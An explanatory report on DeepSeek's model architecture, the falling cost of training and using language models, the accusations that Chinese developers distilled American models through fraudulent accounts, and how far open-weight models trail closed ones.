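Latent attention made V3's cache smaller, but the model still compared each new token with every earlier one, so the work for each token grew with the length of the text. This became a bigger problem once reasoning models were writing tens of thousands of tokens and software agents, which use other programs to carry out long tasks, were accumulating even longer histories.

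V3.2 introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called an indexer scores each earlier token for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

V4 combines this with further compression. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, V4's layers alternate between condensing every 4 tokens and every 128 tokens into a single cache entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which tested a different way of directing attention on V4-Flash, reports that an indexer selects the 512 most relevant entries in 21 of that model's layers, while 20 other layers read all of their heavily condensed entries.

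For a text of a million tokens, the layers with light compression read 512 of 250,000 entries, while the layers with heavy compression read all of their roughly 7,800 entries. Every layer also reads the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most for the next word.

DeepSeek estimates that at this length, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 does, while V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention accounts for a much smaller share of the computation. V4-Pro also has more active parameters than V3.2, so it may well need more computation to answer a short question.

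### V4.1-Flash: half the model for reading

Agents read far more than they write, because each step usually adds to a long history of instructions, files and results. DeepSeek therefore designed V4.1-Flash to use less computation for reading. Its 40 layers are split into a lower half, the encoder, and an upper half, the decoder. In an ordinary transformer, a prompt has to pass through every layer, because each layer computes its cache entries from its own state. In V4.1-Flash, the decoder's long-range cache comes directly from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens can skip the decoder. As a result, reading a token takes half as many active parameters as writing one.

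Layers also share their caches. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, only 4 of the 40 layers store their own long-range entries, and the others reuse those entries or read only recent tokens. DeepSeek stores the entries as 4-bit numbers. NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture* reports that DeepSeek puts the total at 890 bytes per token, down from 3,514 bytes for the previous Flash model.

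The published design accounts for the 890 bytes exactly. Three encoder layers store an entry of 512 numbers for every two tokens, and one decoder layer stores one for every token, for an average of 1,280 numbers per token. At 4 bits each, plus an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, these take up 720 bytes. The indexer's keys add 320 numbers, which take up the other 170 bytes in the standard 4-bit format DeepSeek uses for them, including its scaling factors.

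| Model | Long-range cache per token |
|---|---|
| V1 (2023) | about 389,000 bytes |
| V3 (2024) | about 70,000 bytes |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 3,514 bytes |
| V4.1-Flash (2026) | 890 bytes |

The V1 figure follows from DeepSeek's statement that the cache has shrunk 437-fold since V1, and the V3 figure assumes 16-bit storage. V4.1-Flash needs less than a gigabyte of cache for a million tokens.

Each indexer still had to search the whole text, so DeepSeek narrowed the search in V4.1-Flash's decoder. One layer searches the whole text and selects at most 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only those. Computation per generated token grows by only a quarter when the text grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

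DeepSeek (2026) lowered its prices along with the release, noting that charges for cached input often make up a large share of what an agent costs to run. But V4.1-Flash is harder to host in one respect, because it has nearly twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, plus another 196 billion in lookup tables that store information about short sequences of tokens. When the cache for recent tokens is missing, the system rebuilds it from only the last 128 tokens. The result is only approximate, though DeepSeek reports a negligible effect on quality.

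Sparse attention also helps with training. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, but it started training V4.1-Flash on sequences of 64,000 tokens, using sparse attention from the beginning.

### What was new, and what has spread?

DeepSeek has the strongest claim to have invented latent attention, GRPO and the bias method for balancing experts. Its researchers published all three before V3 came out. The mixture-of-experts design is much older, but DeepSeek made the experts smaller and added the shared one.

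Other methods refined published work. Multi-token prediction came from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, whose models predicted the extra tokens independently, while V3 predicts them in sequence. DualPipe splits the backward pass in the same way as the earlier ZeroBubble method. Researchers had already experimented with 8-bit training, but DeepSeek claims to have been the first to show that it works on an extremely large model. The division of V4.1-Flash into two halves builds on YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper layers reuse the lower layers' cache.

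Other developers have adopted several of DeepSeek's methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, combined latent attention with a mixture of experts much like V3's, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses the sparse attention from V3.2. The open-source program vLLM also supports DeepSeek's sparse form of latent attention, and the researchers who tested V4-Flash used it to run the model on two Nvidia B200 chips.

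DeepSeek has also benefited from methods that others published. It trained V4 and V4.1-Flash with Muon, a method for adjusting weights, which it says makes training faster and more stable. For V4.1-Flash, it applied Muon separately to each attention head, as in GLM-5 and Kimi K3. V4.1-Flash also shares search results between layers, following earlier work called IndexCache.

DeepSeek also publishes much of the code that makes its methods fast. One program from V4 overlaps communication with computation in smaller pieces than before, which speeds up general use of the model by 1.5 to 1.73 times compared with versions that don't combine these steps. But the company credits better data for part of V4.1-Flash's improvement, and other developers can't copy that part unless DeepSeek releases its training text.

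## How fast does the cost of matching a given capability fall?

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls several-fold each year, with central estimates ranging from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Trained models have also become cheaper to use, but prices have fallen much faster for the cheapest models than for the market as a whole.

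### What a rate of decline means

Suppose the cost of reaching a capability falls by a factor of g each year. If it first cost C₀, then after t years it costs:

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

The table applies this to a training run that first cost $100 million.

| Yearly fall (g) | Cost after one year | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | 2.6 years |
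| 16 times | $6 million | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | 1.1 years |

Better algorithms, better training data and cheaper hardware all reduce the cost, and their effects multiply. Researchers usually measure the first two together, as the fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and call the result algorithmic progress. For hardware, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4. If algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP needed by a factor of 3 a year, the dollar cost falls by a factor of about 4.3 a year, and the cost of the $100 million run falls to $1 million after 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

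### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate covers the years before DeepSeek's first models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text used to test how well a model predicts the next word. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, which most writers round to 3.

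This estimate covers only pre-training and is less certain than the original interval suggests. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by the study's lead author, Anson Ho, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year after the data were updated. Ho also concedes that the study wrongly assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, which could have distorted the result considerably.

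A second estimate uses a wider range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. On this scale, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes built in the same way, and the researchers had enough data for only three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The average k across these families was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

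The estimate of 6 times a year has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because the estimates from the Llama families differ. The first two families give 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses a simpler method. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it takes the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold,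 which the title rounds to 60.

For individual scores, the estimated fall in cost ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and some trend lines ran through only two or three models. The author's overall estimate was about 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200, which is more cautious than the title.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the studies measured different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how soon anyone can match an existing model with less compute by any means, including published methods, post-training and text written by stronger models. The 2024 study left out post-training, and the Rosetta Stone study excluded models known to be distilled from others. Catch-up is more relevant to the question of who can soon afford today's capabilities.

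Catch-up rates depend heavily on which model is used as the starting point. Llama 3.1 405B took about 12 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and was at least as good on most tests. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed to match a given capability would fall almost 400-fold. Methods did not improve that fast; Meta had chosen a design that needed a lot of compute, so its model was easy to beat on efficiency.

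A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised this objection about Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. When the author removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they move part of the cost from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model 7.5 months older, with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model cost more to run on the same tests because it generated many more tokens. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained them for those benchmarks.

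Ho's own best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the cost falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. That is a reasonable central figure for a developer following the frontier, although he describes the evidence for it as poor.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Followers can copy an algorithm from a paper, but most developers keep their training data private. So it matters whether algorithms or data have done more to reduce costs.

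In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well short of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

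V3 used about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, so the proportions may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. They also note that many improvements in model design made larger runs possible without making small ones more efficient. Their tests excluded text written by other models, though many developers now train on it.

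### Do small developers get the same gains?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important new methods save a different proportion of compute in small training runs than in large ones. Most estimates assume that the proportion is the same.

Experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token after another, at a range of small sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. But the tested changes made to the transformer since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

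Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text accounts for another factor of 3.7, and it also matters more in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period may be only 20 times.

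The large figure requires a long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the pattern holds, though, a university group or a small company gains much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply. DeepSeek, however, could benefit fully from methods that work best at scale, because V3's training run was hundreds of times larger than the 2023 benchmark.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to make them. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked harder for savings at a fixed size.

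Scale also affects who can discover new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. If the details become public, a follower can adopt such a method after someone else has paid for those tests.

### Was V3 on trend?

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 fit an existing trend of falling costs. He guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year. His argument is worth checking independently, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he made it in an essay calling for strict controls on chip exports.

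OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has not disclosed its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixfold reduction, or a factor of about 2.8 per year.

If the GPT-4 estimate is right, a factor of 2.8 a year is a lower bound on the rate, because V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with a smaller run, and another developer may already have done so. The Rosetta Stone scale allows a rough correction. DeepSeek described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which scores 1.77 on that scale, 0.17 more than GPT-4. With k at 0.168, a gain of 0.17 takes about 2.8 times as much compute. Matching GPT-4 with V3's methods would then have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which means the compute required fell by a factor of about 5 a year.

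Amodei's fourfold yearly rate lies between the two results, so V3's compute was close to what the trend predicted. A comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his own company's model, supports his argument less well. By SemiAnalysis's rough figure for Sonnet's cost, V3's training run cost at most a quarter as much, but a fourfold yearly decline would only have halved the cost in the six months between the two releases. V3 may have been ahead of the trend, or Sonnet may have been the stronger model or have finished training long before its release. Sonnet's cost is too uncertain to show which explanation is right.

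### How fast does the price of using a model fall?

Prices for using models are public, so researchers have far more data on them than on training costs. They still disagree about how fast these prices fall, because "the price of a given capability" can mean several things.

The fastest declines are in the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) cites Epoch AI research that found this price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. These figures don't account for how many tokens an answer takes.

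In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied prices by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. Among models that offered the best performance for their price between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell:

- 5.3 times a year on graduate-level science questions
- 11.7 times a year on competition mathematics
- 4.7 times a year on software repairs, with so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall at all

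High scores became cheaper to reach much faster than low ones. On the science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for scores in the top range and 1.7 a year for scores in the bottom range.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at open-weight models separately. Any company with suitable hardware can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

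Zhu found a much slower decline by tracking prices across the whole market instead of only the best offers. He matched 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Nearly all of the fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025. R1 was among the new models in February. Between January and July 2026, the price at constant capability didn't fall.

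Both results can be right, because a customer who switches to the best offer every few months gets something like the faster decline, while one who stays with the same model saves very little. Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen, but he had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Another Epoch AI study that he cites found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

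Price differences between current models are larger than most of these yearly changes. Artificial Analysis estimates that a test costs about a hundred times as much on Claude Fable 5 ($3.15) as on the weaker V4-Flash (3 cents), so customers still pay far more for the highest scores.

### Why frontier spending keeps rising

Frontier developers use efficiency gains to build more capable models, and they also spend more. A 2024 estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues use in their work on algorithms, is that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Even with chips becoming 1.4 times cheaper a year, that means spending on a training run almost triples annually.

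In the Rosetta Stone equation, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in capability requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data would have provided about 0.3 of that without more compute. To get the other 0.25, developers had to increase compute by a factor of e^(0.25/0.168), or about 4.4, each year. A developer that kept its compute constant would have improved only about half as fast as its rivals.

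Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model of the day on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold each year, as models grew and wrote longer chains of reasoning. For example, if the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

DeepSeek has followed the same pattern. V4-Pro came out 16 months after V3 and took about three times as much compute to pre-train, despite the many savings DeepSeek made in between. The company built a larger model instead of using those savings to reproduce V3 for less.

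### Who benefits when training becomes cheaper?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can reach a higher capability with the same budget. Large spenders can therefore stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread to others.

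A simple case shows how both effects work. Suppose a leader spends L on training and a follower spends S. If the follower's spending stays constant and costs fall by a factor of g a year, the follower reaches the leader's current capability after

t = ln(L/S) / ln(g)

years. If the leader spends ten times as much and costs fall 4.3 times a year, that takes about 19 months. By then the leader has benefited from the same fall in costs. If both have kept their budgets constant, it can still buy ten times as much computation as the follower. On the Rosetta Stone scale, ten times the compute is worth about 0.39 units, slightly more than the gap between the original GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

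Some capabilities become dangerous at a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. For these, the leader's continuing advantage is only limited reassurance, because more developers can reach that level each year, whatever the leader does. But the leader will probably reach it first, which gives others some time to prepare.

Cheaper training alone doesn't close the gap between leaders and followers. It closes only if at least one of the model's simple assumptions fails. The follower's spending might grow faster than the leader's, for example if the leader runs short of money, chips or electricity. DeepSeek's recent fundraising could narrow the gap, but only if American companies increase their budgets more slowly than DeepSeek does.

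The gap would also shrink if extra compute stopped adding much capability. Even if that doesn't happen, followers can catch up on particular tasks. Once a cheap model can reliably translate a contract or fix a routine bug, a more expensive one can't do those tasks much better.

Finally, followers might become more efficient faster than leaders do, because they can study models better than their own and train on those models' answers. But leaders benefit more from methods that work best in large training runs, and from methods and data they keep secret.

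## How much do cheaper developers gain by learning from rivals' models?

A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers can save much of the cost of post-training. It saves far less on pre-training, which made up about 95% of V3's training cost. American companies have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of collecting such answers on a large scale without permission. If they are right, DeepSeek's low costs partly reflect money that its rivals spent, but how much the accused models gained is very uncertain.

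### How distillation works

In distillation, a model called the teacher answers a large set of questions, and a developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The idea is about twenty years old, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

The simplest version uses the same calculation as pre-training, applied to the teacher's text:

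loss = average of −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

The loss at each position is 2.3 if the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 if it gives it 90%. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote, including any intermediate steps.

Reinforcement learning provides much less information per answer than training on another model's answers. The model has to produce a correct solution itself before it can learn from one, and it then gets a single score for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. That run took about 20 times as many GPU-hours as preparing the fine-tuning data afterwards.

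These savings depend on someone having already paid to train the teacher model. The student can't copy an ability that the teacher lacks, and it learns only the skills that the questions bring out. A company that relied on distillation alone would always trail its teacher by at least the time it needs to collect the answers and train on them. To overtake the teacher, it would have to add something of its own, such as better data or further reinforcement learning.

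### What DeepSeek gained from its own teachers

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to fine-tune six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning, to find out whether a smaller model could learn to reason without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* allows a comparison at that size:

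| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5 on AIME 2024, higher than the directly trained model, which was over four times its size. The test has only 30 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain, but distillation did better on all four tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of reasoning models, repeats DeepSeek's conclusion without retesting it. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher model, R1, which a company without a teacher would have to pay.

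V4 combined the two methods. For V4's specialist teachers, more than ten in all, DeepSeek used fine-tuning followed by GRPO, according to the V4 technical report. The final model then learned from them through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers itself. At each position, the training software compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token:

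loss = sum over all tokens of p_student × ln(p_student ÷ p_teacher)

If the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the loss is 0.58. It falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Reducing the loss corrects the student's own mistakes, which may never occur in the teacher's answers.

One version of on-policy distillation needs less compute because it uses only the token the student wrote, but according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek argued that this makes training noisy and unstable. The full version requires the teacher's internal probabilities. A rival that buys answers normally receives only text, so it learns less from each one. DeepSeek also still had to pay for reinforcement learning to create its specialist models.

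### The accusations and the replies

The first public accusations came soon after R1's release. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Persuasion's *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Rules of AI*.

OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a memo on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", The News reported in *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

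Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions |
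| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents and use of tools |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign of 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts.

On 8 September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a public advisory. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies claimed that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies also alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to make training data for R1, and that DeepSeek's claim to have needed little computing was therefore false.

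DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. China's embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

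During peer review of their *Nature* paper, DeepSeek's researchers had already denied that R1 learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. They acknowledged that the base model's training text came from the web and so included some text written by AI.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence, partly from account records, but it did not publish those records. DeepSeek has not published its training data either. The advisory is weaker confirmation than it seems because, according to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation. Still, two competing companies separately reported activity by DeepSeek and Moonshot, so some collection probably took place.

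The newest claim about DeepSeek is less well supported. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train V4.1-Flash-1017. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the claim came from anonymous sources and that no published records support it.

### How much could the exchanges have taught?

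DeepSeek trained R1's small models on 800,000 examples. MiniMax's alleged exchanges total 16 times that number, Moonshot's 4 times and DeepSeek's about a fifth. An exchange isn't necessarily a usable example, because developers discard many answers and a coding agent can take dozens of exchanges to complete a single task.

DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers in some of its exchanges, and even a small number of grades can be useful. To train the model that judged how helpful R1's answers were, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 compare each pair four times. At four comparisons per pair, 150,000 exchanges would produce 37,500 graded pairs, a little over half as many. But if Claude had scored every answer during reinforcement learning, 150,000 exchanges would have covered fewer than 300 of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

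If each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have obtained 750 million tokens and MiniMax 65 billion. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's mid-range model at the time, DeepSeek's tokens would have cost about $11,000 and MiniMax's about $1 million. DeepSeek's tokens would equal about 0.002% of V4-Pro's pre-training text, so they could have mattered only as carefully chosen post-training data. DeepSeek may have collected more from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

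In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an experiment on a related question. OpenAI trained copies of the same pre-trained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it did better only with the largest amount of computation tested for answering, and did worse than the other student with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

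This comparison measures the extra value of seeing the teacher's exact reasoning, not the value of distillation itself, because both students learned from the teacher. It suggests that a developer that can do its own reinforcement learning can partly make up for not seeing that reasoning.

### Does distillation explain the catch-up?

Those who think distillation explains most of cheaper developers' progress can point to DeepSeek's own results. Training on 800,000 examples raised a small model far above what direct reinforcement learning achieved, so millions of answers from Claude could plausibly save a follower much of the work of learning how to train a coding agent. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within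 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic identified the traffic correctly, MiniMax evidently valued answers from the newest model.

The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) claims more modestly that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". This claim is easier to defend because it requires only that distillation save some time.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that distillation explains little. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model by rewarding correct answers and the right format, without any worked examples. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AI-written text in the base model's training data may have helped, but the low starting score shows that it had not taught the model to solve these problems reliably. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested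 DeepSeek's method didn't need OpenAI's examples.

Distillation also explains very little of why V3 cost only $5.6 million to train. V3 was cheap mainly because of its mixture-of-experts design, which a developer can't learn from a rival's answers. The savings in pre-training came mostly from engineering, though Just Security's argument that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" may be true of the finished assistants.

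Even Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that copies of American models do not reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The number of attempts also doesn't show how many succeeded. OpenAI said that the 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning it recorded in July were "not necessarily successful".

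Distillation was therefore probably a minor factor in DeepSeek's low costs up to R1. It may have mattered more for the coding agents of 2026, especially at Moonshot and MiniMax, whose alleged exchanges are far more numerous and focus on coding. Anthropic has recently made its models' reasoning much harder to collect, so Chinese models' progress should slow if it depended mainly on that reasoning. But The Information's sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had switched to OpenAI's models, so it would be hard to interpret progress that continued at the same pace.

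### Responses from companies and governments

The leading American developers no longer show users the full reasoning of their models. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had reduced the data taken by distillers by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reported that in automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies were measuring their own defences, and the figures don't cover ordinary final answers, which a company can't withhold from its customers.

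Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies elsewhere that are more than 50% owned by entities from China and other unsupported countries. An executive put the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*.

The companies also share signs of suspicious activity. The Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety body, distinguishes "adversarial distillation" from authorised distillation, which is done within a company or under a licence that permits it. By this definition, training on R1's answers is authorised, because DeepSeek invited it.

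The legal position is less clear. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the Senate that the American companies consider distillation a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. Toner (2026) uses "distillation" simply to mean generating training data with another model. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's output, and American developers have themselves trained on other people's work without permission. OpenAI defends such training as fair use, and Persuasion points out that this defence could weaken a case against DeepSeek.

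The US government has begun to treat distillation as a matter of national security. On 22 April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would require assessments of distillation campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, Kratsios issued a memo accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promising that the government would help American companies identify it, according to Newsday. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

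## How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models?

In 2026, most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The lag tends to be longer on tests that developers haven't seen and on tasks with many steps than on public benchmarks. The leading open-weight model is often not DeepSeek's, since Moonshot and Z.ai have both overtaken DeepSeek at times.

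### How to measure the lag

The simplest method takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the release dates:

lag = open model's release date − release date of the first closed model to reach its score

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results on many benchmarks into one number, which makes it convenient for measuring the gap. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind.

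DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse by the same method. It came out on 1 December 2025 and scores 146.5, but OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, at least seven and a half months earlier. Epoch had no index score for V4-Pro when it published these figures in May 2026.

An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 28 May, no better open model had appeared on the index, and K2.6's lag had grown to more than six months. Epoch therefore averages the lag over every day in a period.

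Epoch also allows for the large uncertainty in the scores. The interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a clearly stronger model. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations.

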